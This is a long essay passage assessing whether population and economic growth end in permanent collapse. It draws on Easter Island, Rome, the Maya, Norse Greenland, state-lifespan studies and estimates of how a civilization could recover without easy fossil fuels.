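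The genomes also show that the island was less cut off than the comparison with an isolated planet suggests. About 10% of the islanders' ancestry was Native American, and the two populations mixed between about 1250 and 1430, before Europeans reached the Pacific.

### The disaster of the 1860s

The island did suffer a population collapse, but it came after European contact and had nothing to do with the forest. In 1862 and 1863, slave traders from Peru seized about a third of the islanders. Many of the captives died of smallpox. A few survivors returned and unintentionally brought the disease home, where it killed most of the people who had remained.

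Brander and Taylor give these estimates of the population:

| Date | Population |
|---|---|
| 1722 | About 3,000 |
| 1774 | About 2,000 |
| 1862 | About 3,000 |
| 1877 | 111 |
| Early 1990s | About 2,100 |

The island lost 96% of its people in 15 years. Before the raids, the treeless island supported about as many people as it had 140 years earlier. The early figures are rough estimates from short visits, but they contain no evidence that the loss of the forest was still reducing the population.

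This history also shows the limits of Wiley's argument that distance protects societies from one another's troubles. Easter Island was extremely remote, yet a few slave ships and the smallpox that followed destroyed most of its population.

### A lost forest without a proven crash

Defenders of the older view are right that the island lost its forest. It once had a great many palms but had none by the time Europeans arrived, and people were at least partly responsible. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues accept that the loss of timber eventually ended long-distance voyages, and they say their genetic results can't measure environmental damage.

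Researchers mainly disagree about whether losing the forest greatly reduced the number of people the island could feed. Brander and Taylor's model assumes that it did, because the model treats forest and soil as one stock. But Davis and colleagues write that the islanders burned palms to improve poor soil for farming, and later relied more on rock gardens. Clearing the forest may therefore have increased the harvest on land, at least for a time, while making it harder to fish at sea. The islanders still got an estimated 35 to 45% of their food from the sea.

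Society may also have changed drastically without a large loss of population. Brander and Taylor report that statue carving had stopped by about 1500, when a new weapon-like tool appeared and many people moved into caves or fortified homes. They take this as evidence of violent conflict. If they are right, the island may have lost some of its social complexity, a change that can't be detected from the genomes.

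The timing of the later changes fits Diamond's account less well. In 1722, many statues were still standing, people still worshipped them, and the Dutch saw no obvious signs of war, though they stayed only a day. By 1774, islanders had toppled almost all the statues and abandoned the cult. The clearest break in the island's culture therefore came after first contact with Europeans.

Easter Island is good evidence that people can use up an important resource and fail to replace it, but not that this must cause a population crash. The islanders lost their forest and their ocean-going canoes but found other ways to feed themselves, so their population probably did not fall as much as Diamond described. The world could also lose something irreplaceable without losing most of its people, if what remained could still meet their basic needs.

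The island isn't an example of permanent population collapse either. Chile's 2017 census counted about 7,750 residents, more than twice the estimate for 1862. But this recovery is weak evidence of whether humanity could recover from a global collapse. Immigrants from Tahiti and Chile helped the population grow again, and ships and aircraft now bring supplies. Survivors of a worldwide disaster would have no outside society to help them.

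## What Rome, the Maya and wider surveys show

Easter Island was small, and its population probably didn't crash before Europeans arrived. Larger societies that certainly suffered great losses are a better test of the argument that growth ends in permanent collapse. A past collapse supports the whole argument only if growth that ran into a physical limit caused it, the losses were great, and people never recovered from them. No famous case clearly meets all three conditions, though the Maya cities of Central America come close.

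### The western Roman Empire

At its height, the Roman Empire had 60 to 70 million people, according to Luke Kemp (2025) in *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse. During the fifth century, Germanic kings took over the western provinces one by one, and the last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476. The eastern half, with its capital at Constantinople, lasted almost another thousand years.

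The losses varied greatly from place to place. Kemp imagines a woman born in Britain in 360, who could have grown up among market towns, coins and Latin speakers. By sixty, she would have been living in a country without large towns or currency. A landowner in southern France might have noticed little except a change in who collected the taxes.

The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argued in 2005 that ordinary people lost a great deal too. Even peasants in Roman Italy had owned well-made pottery and lived under tiled roofs, which later became rare. Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Rome*, considers the economy and population decisive because they show what the collapse was like for the vast majority of people, who were not rich and left no writings.

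Some Roman achievements took much longer to match than others:

| Measure | Roman level | When Europeans matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's population | 36 million in AD 200 | About 1000 |
| Widest dome | 43 metres (the Pantheon) | 1436, in Florence |
| Largest city in western Europe | About 1 million (Rome) | About 1800, in London |
| Population of the city of Rome | About 1 million | 1930s |

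The figures for Europe's population are rough estimates from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The lowest is 26 million, in about 600. Europe therefore lost just over a quarter of its people in four centuries, or about 0.08% a year, while the western government broke up in less than a hundred years.

The city of Rome shrank by about 97%, to 30,000 people. But Kemp argues in *The rewards of ruin* that much of the population left when the state stopped supplying free grain. In Syria's recent civil war, about 20 times as many people fled their homes as died. Archaeologists have trouble telling flight from death, because both leave fewer houses and graves behind.

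Historians still disagree about why the western Roman Empire fell. In 1984, Alexander Demandt counted 210 proposed causes. The main proposals include civil wars, invasions, epidemics, a colder climate and the loss of North Africa's taxes after the Vandals took Carthage in 439.

Growth against a physical limit is one of the weaker explanations, because the western empire was probably shrinking long before it fell. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, note that people had long been leaving the countryside when imperial power collapsed. Lead dust in Greenland's ice, much of it from Roman silver smelting, also suggests an early decline. Joseph McConnell and colleagues reported in 2018 that this pollution dropped sharply after an epidemic began in 165 and stayed low for more than 500 years. The eastern empire had similar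 laws and armies and at least as many people to feed, yet it survived.

### The Classic Maya lowlands

The Maya built hundreds of cities in the forests of what are now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico. The forest hid most of their buildings until archaeologists began to survey it with lasers from aircraft. Some pulses pass between the leaves and reach the ground, revealing the shapes of houses, roads and farm terraces.

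In 2018, Marcello Canuto, Francisco Estrada-Belli and colleagues mapped 61,480 structures in 2,144 square kilometres of northern Guatemala. They estimated that 7 to 11 million people had lived in the 95,000 square kilometres of the central lowlands between about 650 and 800. In 2025, Estrada-Belli and colleagues raised the estimate to 9.5 to 16 million. At the structure density found in 2018, the whole region would have about 2.7 million structures, so the 2018 estimate works out to 2.6 to 4 people per structure. Such estimates depend heavily on how many structures were houses and how many were in use at the same time.

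Between about 750 and 900, kings in one Maya city after another stopped putting up dated monuments. The last known date at Palenque is 799, and the last at Tikal is 869. People gradually left the cities, and many estimates put the population loss in the central lowlands at around 90%.

Growth probably contributed to this collapse. The Maya had cleared much of the forest, terraced hillsides and drained wetlands to feed a dense population. They had little spare capacity to grow food when the rains failed. Nicholas Evans and colleagues (2018) used the chemistry of lake sediments to estimate that rainfall during the worst droughts was on average 41 to 54% lower than today.

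Daniel James and colleagues published a more detailed record in 2025, from a stalagmite in a cave in northern Yucatán. The stalagmite's layers are thick enough to separate wet seasons from dry ones, which matters because maize depends on wet-season rain. Farmers can live on stored food after one bad harvest, but hardly after several. The researchers found eight droughts between 871 and 1021 in which the wet season failed for at least three years in a row, the longest lasting 13 years.

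This record is strong evidence of severe drought in the north, but it starts too late to explain the first collapses in the south. Palenque had stopped putting up monuments 72 years earlier. The great northern city of Chichén Itzá flourished during part of this dry period. Plunkett and Swindles (2022) warn in *Bucking the trend* that matching the dates of climate and social changes can mislead. They studied a remote upland site in Ireland where people stayed through the climate swings of the past thousand years. In the Maya lowlands, inscriptions also record frequent wars between cities, which could have turned a food shortage into a political collapse.

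The central lowlands have still not regained their former population. Petén, the Guatemalan region that contains Tikal, had about 25,000 people in the early 1960s. By the 2018 census it had about 546,000, or 15 per square kilometre. The lowest laser-based estimate of the former population density of the central lowlands as a whole is more than 70 per square kilometre.

Lasting damage to the land doesn't seem to explain this. Andreas Mueller and colleagues (2010) studied lake sediments and found that the forest and soils recovered within about 80 to 280 years. The geographer B. L. Turner and the archaeologist Jeremy Sabloff suggested in 2012 that people had less reason to return because trade had moved from inland routes to the coast. A region can therefore stay nearly empty for a thousand years even after its natural resources recover.

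The collapse in the central lowlands was long-lasting and possibly permanent, but the Maya people and their languages survived. The Maya built new cities in the north, and their last independent kingdom held out against Spain until 1697. Guatemala's 2018 census alone counted about 6.2 million Maya.

### Norse Greenland

Norse farmers from Iceland settled in southwestern Greenland around 985. They kept cattle and sheep, hunted seals and sold walrus ivory to Europe. Recent estimates suggest they never numbered more than about 3,000. They left the smaller of their two settlements in the fourteenth century. The last written record of the larger one describes a wedding in 1408, and archaeologists find little sign of the Norse after about 1450.

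Diamond blamed damage to soil and woodland, a colder climate, shrinking trade, conflict with the Inuit, and the settlers' refusal to give up European habits. But their bone chemistry shows that they did change their diet, eating more and more food from the sea. Riris and colleagues argue that this protected them against crop failures in the short term but made them more vulnerable to long-term cooling.

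The Norse may also have depleted a resource. James Barrett and colleagues found in 2020 that later walrus exports came from smaller animals, probably hunted farther north. Hunters were therefore travelling farther for less ivory, just as European demand was weakening. But this was a limit on what the colony could sell, and there is no good evidence that its population was still growing when it failed.

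The Norse settlement never recovered, although many of its people may have sailed away rather than died. The Inuit, whose ancestors had reached Greenland by about 1300, stayed. They had kayaks, warm skin clothing and harpoons for catching seals through the winter ice. Greenland now has about 57,000 people, almost twenty times the Norse peak, and most of them are Inuit. The cold greatly lowered Greenland's carrying capacity for dairy farmers but had much less effect on its capacity for seal hunters.

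### How collapse can save resources

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter explains collapse by what economists call diminishing marginal returns, without assuming that anything runs out. He argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers or irrigation works, and that they have to pay for each addition every year. People tend to use the cheapest solutions first, so later ones bring less benefit for the same cost.

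Suppose a society spends C on complexity each year and gets a benefit of 20√C. These numbers are invented, but they show how the theory works:

| Yearly cost of complexity | Yearly benefit | Surplus in a normal year | Surplus if a drought cuts the benefit by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 225 | 300 | 75 | 0 |

The surplus is largest when the society spends 100. If it keeps adding complexity until it spends 225, it has no more to spare than when it spent 25, and one drought uses up everything it has. A collapse back to 25 would leave people no worse off in normal years and safer in bad ones.

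Rome is one of Tainter's main examples. Conquest paid well at first. In 167 BC, the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped taxing their own citizens. Once the empire ran out of rich neighbours to conquer, it had to pay for its army from each year's harvest. Emperors kept reducing the silver in the coins, and by about AD 270 the main silver coin contained less than 5%. Taxes rose, and Tainter argues that some peasants came to prefer the invaders' rule.

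Tainter doubts that running out of resources is enough to explain collapse, because dealing with shortages is one of the things complex societies do. Anyone who blames a shortage still has to explain why the government failed to respond. The two theories also differ about the aftermath. Survivors stay poor if their society destroyed its soil, but may soon live better if it only became too complex to maintain. In the second case, a new source of energy could let them build a complex society again.

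The theory suggests why a civilization might crash near a limit (premise 4), since every shortage would require another costly solution. But diminishing returns don't make a crash unavoidable, because a society could stop at 100 or cut its costs gradually. Tainter later described how the Byzantine Empire did this in the seventh century, when it lost much of its territory, simplified its government and survived. The table also leaves out the harm caused by the fall itself. A city that depends on aqueducts and grain ships can't go back to village life without many people moving or dying.

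The theory is also hard to test, because nobody can measure the total benefit of a government. If the only evidence that returns had fallen too far is the collapse itself, the theory would fit any collapse.

### Whether a collapse is inevitable

In *Melancholy Hues* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé draws on Tainter to argue that collapse is inevitable and that people should accept and manage it. He thinks green growth can't prevent overshoot, because the world economy still uses more materials as it grows. He also rejects degrowth, a deliberate reduction of output in rich countries, because he thinks voters would refuse it. He cites a calculation that cutting carbon emissions this way would cost about $2,100 a ton, compared with an estimated $185 of damage from each ton.

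Naudé's remaining option is for governments to prepare policies in advance that would soften the collapse, such as taxing non-renewable resources instead of work. Naudé borrows the chemist Ugo Bardi's idea that collapse is "not a bug, but a feature" of complex systems. The collapse might clear away outdated institutions and make room for a new kind of economy.

Naudé's argument doesn't establish that collapse is inevitable. He lists six paths that Bardi thinks a complex system can follow, including endless growth and a plateau. He gives good reasons to reject endless growth, but they don't rule out a plateau. His objections to degrowth show that people are unlikely to shrink the economy on purpose, but they don't show that growth can't slow for other reasons.

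Naudé himself describes such a slowdown in a companion paper, *We Already Live in a Degrowth World* (2023). He writes that growth in income per person in western Europe has been falling since the 1950s and 1960s and is now about as slow as in the 1860s. He regards this as harmful stagnation, but it is not a collapse. The paper treats collapse as one possible future and great wealth from new technology as another.

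### Diamond and his critics

Diamond's *Collapse* examines environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, the loss of trading partners and a society's response to its problems. Diamond emphasises the last, and the book's subtitle refers to how societies "choose to fail or succeed". He doesn't claim that growth always ends in collapse. For example, he describes how Japan's rulers protected the country's forests from the seventeenth century onwards.

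Patricia McAnany, who studies the Maya, and Norman Yoffee, who studies ancient Mesopotamia, edited a reply called *Questioning Collapse* (2009). Its contributors argue that societies rarely disappear and that people usually move, change how they live and keep much of their culture. They also object to blaming societies for choosing to fail, especially where European conquest did much of the harm. McAnany and Yoffee regard the millions of living Maya as evidence of resilience.

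In a 2010 review, Diamond replied that it makes little sense to call a society resilient if most of its people vanished or it lost writing and government for centuries. He is right that the survival of Maya languages doesn't undo the loss of population in the cities of Petén. McAnany and Yoffee are also right that the fall of a state need not be a disaster for its people, and that "the Maya collapsed" is misleading. The two sides disagree more about which losses matter most than about what happened.

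### Kemp's argument about inequality

Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* focuses on power rather than the environment. He uses "Goliath" to mean a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. According to The Irish Times' review (2025), Kemp thinks that prosperity leads the rich to compete for status and take over the state, and that when a drought, disease or invasion arrives, people who have lost faith in their rulers no longer work together to resist it. The Tyee (2025) traces much of this analysis to the historian Peter Turchin, who blames collapse on competition among elites and a widening gap between rich and poor.

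If Kemp is right, a physical limit may start a crisis, but inequality determines whether a society survives it. Past collapses would then be weaker evidence about growth than about government.

His book begins with a collapse that looks permanent. Cahokia, near modern St Louis, grew into a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people around 1050, soon after maize farming became common there. Its rulers held mass human sacrifices. Within about fifty years of the first signs of trouble, half the population was gone, and a little over a century later people had abandoned the whole region. Nobody rebuilt the city, but much of its culture lived on in other Native American communities.

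Kemp argues that many ordinary people were better off after a collapse. In continental Europe, skeletons from after the fall of Rome are taller than earlier ones and have fewer signs of disease and tooth decay. Kemp suggests that people kept more of their grain once the tax collectors had gone, ate more meat, and caught fewer diseases because they lived outside the cities.

Taller skeletons are weaker evidence than they seem, because Malthus's theory would also predict them after many deaths, when fewer people share the same land and each has more to eat. Kemp acknowledges this effect and notes that men's heights and wages also rose after the Black Death, which few people would consider good overall. He also estimates that Romans were 8 centimetres shorter than they might have been without the empire, but this assumes that an earlier increase in height would have continued.

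The evidence from skeletons in the Greek city of Thessaloniki is more mixed. *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)* reports that twenty-year-olds could expect to live another 24.4 years before Roman rule and 21.9 years under it, which fits Kemp's view that empires were bad for people's health. But the figure stayed at about 20 or 21 years throughout the Byzantine period and fell to 12.7 years after it ended, when Kemp's theory might suggest an improvement.

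It is also hard to show that inequality was the main cause. In an interview reported in *History is best told as a story of organised crime*, Kemp says growing inequality consistently came before collapse, including among the Maya and in western Rome. Yet he also cites a review of 28 premodern states, which found that inequality averaged more than three-quarters of its theoretical maximum. If nearly every state was that unequal, high inequality alone can't explain why one of them fell in a particular century. A proper test would also need to count the states where inequality grew without a collapse following.

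Kemp is much more worried about the next collapse than about past ones. He puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at between 20 and 50%, according to Peace Magazine's review, *Goliath’s Curse* (2026). The reviewer, Stephen Riggins, thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm from inequality, and suggests that past collapses may not be a guide to the future. The second objection is important because there is no historical record of global collapses from which to calculate such odds, so the estimate depends on Kemp's judgement of modern dangers such as nuclear war.

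### How long states last

A survey of hundreds of states is less dependent on a few famous ruins. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used survival analysis, a method that doctors use to study the risk of death at different ages. It estimates the chance that a state which has lasted to a given age will end within the next year. If that chance is always h, the share of states that last t years is

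share surviving = e^(−ht)

With h at 0.5% a year, states last 200 years on average, and 22% end within their first 50 years. If the risk instead started at zero and rose steadily to 0.5% a year at age 200, only about 3% would end in their first 50 years.

Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Their main database covered 324 premodern states, and Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a second database of 291. An earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age. Scheffer's team suggests that environmental damage, growing complexity and inequality, among other factors, might weaken older states, but lifespans alone can't show which of these matters.

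Some evidence suggests that societies lose the ability to recover. The Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the one before. Garrett associates this kind of slowdown with fragility.

However, Kemp, who helped to build the main database, writes in *Goliath's Curse* that most states did not end in societal collapse. He explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) that an end date in the database may mark the ruin of a whole society or just a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Rome's change from republic to empire can also count as an ending. The database leaves out the Maya and Easter Island because it was unclear whether they qualified as states or when they began and ended.

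States missing from the records could even create part of the apparent ageing. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* warns that historical databases may include too few short-lived states. A kingdom that fell after ten years is less likely to have left records than one that lasted three centuries. If many such kingdoms are missing, young states will look safer than they were.

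It is also unclear whether bigger states are more fragile. Kemp calculates that states lasted 326 years on average, while empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155. But in *Cliopatria*, a database that maps nearly 700 large states over 5,400 years, most states lasted a few centuries, including the largest. These figures give little support to the idea that growth itself causes societies to collapse, especially since a state can have a large territory without its population being near its limit.

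### Thirty thousand years of population downturns

Riris and colleagues studied falls in population rather than the ends of states. They used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, as a rough record of how many people lived there over the past 30,000 years. For each region, they fitted an exponential growth curve and looked for periods when the number of dates was well below it. They found 154 of these downturns.

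The median downturn lasted 98 years. In about a third of cases, activity fell by more than half. By the end of the downturn, 86% of the populations were still below their starting level, though 40% had regained at least 90% of it. The researchers scored each recovery by comparing the greatest loss with the part that still remained at the end:

recovery score = 2 × greatest loss / (greatest loss + remaining loss) − 1

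A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The median was 0.64, which means a typical population had regained about 78% of what it lost. The score measures recovery only up to the end of the downturn, so many populations probably regained the rest later, though a new downturn often came first.

Farming and herding societies had downturns more often than hunter-gatherers. The researchers also found that populations with more frequent downturns suffered smaller losses and recovered better, perhaps because survivors learned from each crisis. Part of this result may come from how the researchers measured frequency. They divided the number of downturns so far by the length of the current one, so a shorter downturn gives a higher frequency, and short downturns may be milder for reasons other than learning.

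The survey is good evidence that population losses were common and usually partial, and that recovery was often slow, but it is weak evidence about limits on growth. The researchers could not identify a clear cause for 65 of the downturns, and the most common known cause was dry weather. A population can also fall below an exponential curve because its growth has slowed, which would be a step towards a plateau.

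### Why the past is an uncertain guide

Books about collapse focus on dramatic cases, because a society that levelled off quietly leaves no mystery to solve and few ruins. Even Riris and colleagues left out studies that reported no downturn, so their survey can't show what proportion of societies avoided one. Readers of this literature will therefore tend to overestimate how often growth ended in a crash.

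Past collapses were also regional, so people elsewhere kept skills that the collapsed societies lost. Western Europeans in the Middle Ages recovered much Greek science and medicine through Arabic translations, and later through Byzantine scholars. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and Kemp notes that infant mortality and extreme poverty then fell faster than in neighbouring countries. But Somalis could still import medicines and mobile phones and receive money from relatives abroad.

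Tainter thinks regional collapse is no longer possible in the same way. A state that fails today usually gets support from other countries or comes under their control, so he expects any future collapse of complexity to be worldwide. If he is right, the quick recoveries in the historical record may be too optimistic a guide. But support between countries could also prevent many collapses that would have happened in the past.

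Few of these societies grew nearly as fast as the modern world. Naudé cites estimates that population grew by about 0.01% a year when farming began and by 1.6% a year over the past seventy years. In Hutchinson's model of delayed feedback, a population growing by 0.1% a year overshoots its limit only if it takes more than 370 years to respond, whereas at 1.6% a delay of 23 years is enough. Ancient societies usually had far more time to adjust, so their collapses are more likely to have come from droughts, wars, epidemics or gradual damage to the land than from rapid growth.

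## What would make a collapse permanent

After Rome fell, western Europe took centuries to regain what it had lost, but nearly all of its coal was still in the ground. People rebuilding after a modern collapse would find that earlier generations had already taken much of the coal, oil and ore that was easiest to extract. This is the main argument for premise 5, that nobody can undo the crash.

### Hoyle's one chance

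The British astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964) that if humanity failed, no other species could climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology, because the coal, oil and high-grade ores would be gone. In the passage, which Today in Science History reprints, he was answering the common assumption that another species would eventually develop intelligence and take our place. "This is a one-shot affair," he wrote, and he thought the same was true of every other planetary system. McInnes applies the same idea on a larger scale, claiming that a crash in space would leave survivors too few resources to try again.

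Hoyle's argument has four steps:

1. A society needs coal, oil and rich ores to develop advanced technology.
2. The first civilization uses up the deposits that are easy to reach.
3. Nature does not replace them in time.
4. Nothing else can do their job for a society that is starting again.

New coal certainly won't form in time for human survivors, but it might for a new species, which is what Hoyle was writing about. The coal in the world's largest coal mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, formed about 60 million years ago. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another 600 million years, so new coal could form before another intelligent species evolved. Von Hoerner, who expected another chance to follow a failure, pointed out that even delays this long are short by astronomical standards.

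### What people destroy and what they only move

Burning coal destroys it as a fuel, and nuclear fission uses up uranium. Metals can be reused, because a copper wire contains the same atoms as the ore it came from. Most copper ore today is less than 1% copper, while old wiring is almost pure, so a ruined city would be a far richer source of metal than most modern mines.

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined the prospects for recovery in a draft from 2019 and 2020, which she posted two years later with a warning that parts were probably wrong. She expects scrap to help survivors greatly. They could melt down steel from abandoned cities before they had to learn to smelt ore, and salvage parts that are very hard to make from scratch. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but survivors could use one good salvaged screw to cut many more.

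Arepo (2025) expects much less from scrap, suggesting in the essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* that much of the metal people have ever refined would corrode into thinly spread particles within about 500 years. But the source of that figure, Alan Weisman's *The World Without Us*, describes aluminium and stainless steel parts that are still solid after 500 years. Ordinary steel does rust, but rust is roughly 60% iron, about as much as rich iron ore, so a rusted bridge is still worth smelting unless water has carried the rust away.

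Recycling also loses some metal. If each round loses 5%, half the metal is gone after 13 or 14 rounds. Arepo assumes one round every ten years, so losing half would take about 130 years. Steel in buildings usually lasts much longer than ten years, and with one round every 40 years, losing half would take more than 500 years. Survivors could also mine new ore during that time, though of lower quality than the ore their ancestors used.

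Phosphorus may be a more serious problem, because crops can't grow without it and nothing can replace it. Much of the phosphorus that modern farms spread on fields washes into the sea. Rodriguez thinks that deposits will last at least several more centuries and that small farms could use crushed bones. That would be enough for a first recovery, but it might not be enough if civilization collapsed and recovered many times.

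### How much easy coal is left

Hoyle thought that people had exhausted the necessary fuels or soon would. Sixty years later, a great deal of coal remains. In 2018, the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine alone produced about 100 million tons, which Rodriguez notes was twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. People could reach its coal without deep shafts, though today's miners use enormous machines to remove the soil and rock above it.

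Early industry needed little coal by modern standards. If British output grew steadily from about 5 million tons in 1750 to 50 million in 1850, the total for the century was roughly 2 billion tons. The world now burns that much in less than three months. A few large deposits could therefore fuel a second industrial revolution, but today's economy could empty them quickly.

*Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a supplement to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, gives estimates of 1 to 3 trillion tonnes for the carbon in all recoverable fossil fuels. At the present rate of about 10 billion tonnes a year, the supply would last 100 to 300 years, but if use grew by 2% a year, it would last only 55 to 97. A society without modern equipment could reach only part of this supply.

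Whether a collapse would be permanent therefore depends heavily on when it happens. If energy use grew 2% a year, waste heat would warm the Earth by 6 K in about 310 years. A civilization that relied on fossil fuels would have burned them all long before then, so it could keep growing that long only by switching to something like fusion. Unless it switched early and left coal in the ground, the survivors of its collapse would face the situation Hoyle described. His argument is therefore stronger for the late collapse predicted from growth than for one in the next few decades.

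### Restarting industry without fossil fuels

*Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (Dartnell, 2015) considers a society with no coal or oil. Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization, concluded that rebuilding a modern civilization this way might be possible but would be extremely difficult, according to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*.

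Making some electricity would be fairly easy. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators and other scavenged parts. In an experiment Rodriguez describes, a traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. But the average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, so supplying a modern economy this way would take nearly one windmill per person. A few windmills could still run workshops, pumps and radios.

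Heat is a bigger problem, because making steel, bricks and cement takes a lot of it. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell explains that mirrors can concentrate sunlight but can hardly match the temperature of a blast furnace. Survivors would have to burn something, and the best candidate is charcoal, made by heating wood with little air. Lall's *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (2015) highlights Dartnell's main example, the Brazilian ironworks that run their blast furnaces on charcoal.

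The difficulty is that charcoal needs so much land. If a hectare of managed woodland grows four tonnes of dry wood a year, that wood contains about 20,000 kilowatt-hours of energy, roughly half of which is lost in making charcoal. At that rate, replacing the coal that Britain mined in 1850 would take about 35 million hectares, one and a half times the area of Great Britain but less than 1% of the world's forests. Giving eight billion people as much energy per person as Europeans use now would take about 32 billion hectares, more than twice the Earth's land area.

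Charcoal could therefore support a small industrial society but not one like ours. Hoyle was probably wrong that nothing could replace coal for a society starting again. But nobody has shown that a society running on wood and water power could develop the solar panels or nuclear reactors it would need to grow much larger.

History provides little evidence about whether a society could industrialize again after a collapse, because industrialization has started only once. Rodriguez notes that China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines, and some historians think it came close to an industrial revolution. Others think Britain's success depended on an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention. Industry spread from Britain so quickly that no other region had time to industrialize independently,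 so it is impossible to tell which view is right.

### How many people would survive

Nobody can rebuild anything if everyone dies. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, considered three disasters of increasing severity and looked for the point at which extinction would become more likely than not:

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance that the survivors die out |
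|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a severe change of climate, such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | A worse nuclear winter and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999 to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None | Passes 50% somewhere in this range |

The last column is her judgement. She spent only 5 to 10 hours on whether people could survive without modern supplies of food, water and power, and relied mainly on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. She had better evidence on how many people a new population needs. A group of 100 to 1,000 is probably large enough to avoid serious inbreeding, and the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

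Survival would also depend on practical skills. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez expects that at least 50 million of them could keep feeding themselves without modern supplies.

Her strongest argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. As with Wiley's space colonies, this is correct only if the groups fail independently, and a nuclear winter or a new disease could hit them all at once. If the survivors instead formed only eight groups of a million, each with the same 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 92% even if the groups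 failed independently.

The population might also fail to grow back. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the anthology *Essays on Longtermism*, draws on chapters by Geruso and Spears and by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden to argue that populations don't automatically rebound. If a disaster left 80 million people, growth of 1% a year would bring the population back to eight billion in about 460 years. At 0.01% a year, the rate when farming began, recovery would take 46,000 years, and if births stayed below replacement, the population would never recover.

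Lasting low fertility is easier to imagine in a rich society than after a severe collapse, because most survivors would lose the schools, salaries and reliable contraception that help to keep families small today. High death rates are a more likely obstacle to population growth, but Rodriguez expects soap, clean water and basic knowledge of germs to keep death rates well below those of the distant past.

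### What crops and knowledge would survive

Farming would probably return wherever the climate allowed. People in several parts of the world invented it independently after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. Survivors would also have better crops than the first farmers, if they kept growing them or found usable seeds in a seed bank. Rodriguez estimates that with good tools, fertilizer and crop rotation, one farm worker could support five other people, which would leave many free for other work.

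Books would preserve much of the theory. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez counts some 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Paper can last for centuries in a dry climate. But books are a poor way to learn practical skills, and people may not understand them after several centuries of language change. *Irrecoverable collapse* notes that researchers have developed ways to store data almost indefinitely but have hardly studied how to make the data understandable to a society without modern technology.

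People can also lose a skill while its products are still around them. Europeans largely forgot how to make concrete after Rome fell, although the Pantheon was still standing. Islanders in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Small groups are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils learn a little less than their teacher knew, and a group with few pupils may have none who surpass the teacher.

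The climate might be the most lasting obstacle. When she posted her draft in 2022, Rodriguez wrote that she had become somewhat more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder. If waste heat caused the collapse, however, the planet would cool afterward, unless the heat had already set off a runaway greenhouse effect.

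### Estimates of recovery

Most published estimates come from researchers who study existential risks, which are threats to humanity's whole future. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) includes a category for collapses from which humanity can never recover. This is one of three main types of existential catastrophe in his scheme, along with extinction and a dystopia that nobody can escape, according to *Human extinction*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe* (2020) adds that disasters that kill billions of people are probably far more likely than extinction or irreversible collapse.

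Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 covers all existential catastrophes in the next hundred years, and most of it comes from AI and engineered pandemics. He puts climate change and other environmental damage, the risks most relevant to the argument from growth, at about 1 in 1,000 each. These figures are his personal judgements.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill is also fairly confident of recovery, even from a disaster that killed 99% of people. Arepo quotes his estimate, also a judgement, that the chance of recovery is at least 95% with today's resources but below 90% if people have used up the easily reached fossil fuels. By these figures, using up those fuels would at least double the chance that a collapse is permanent.

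Rodriguez's draft contains the most detailed calculation, and puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99%. It treats recovery as a race against natural disasters that could wipe out the survivors, such as an asteroid. Her results match this formula:

chance of recovery = L / (L + T)

L is the average time until a natural extinction, and T is the average time recovery takes. She sets L at 870,000 years, based on how long the genus *Homo* has already survived. For T, she starts with her estimate that a farming society takes between 10,000 and 90,000 years on average to industrialize, then assumes that surviving knowledge, equipment and institutions would make this 3 to 90 times faster.

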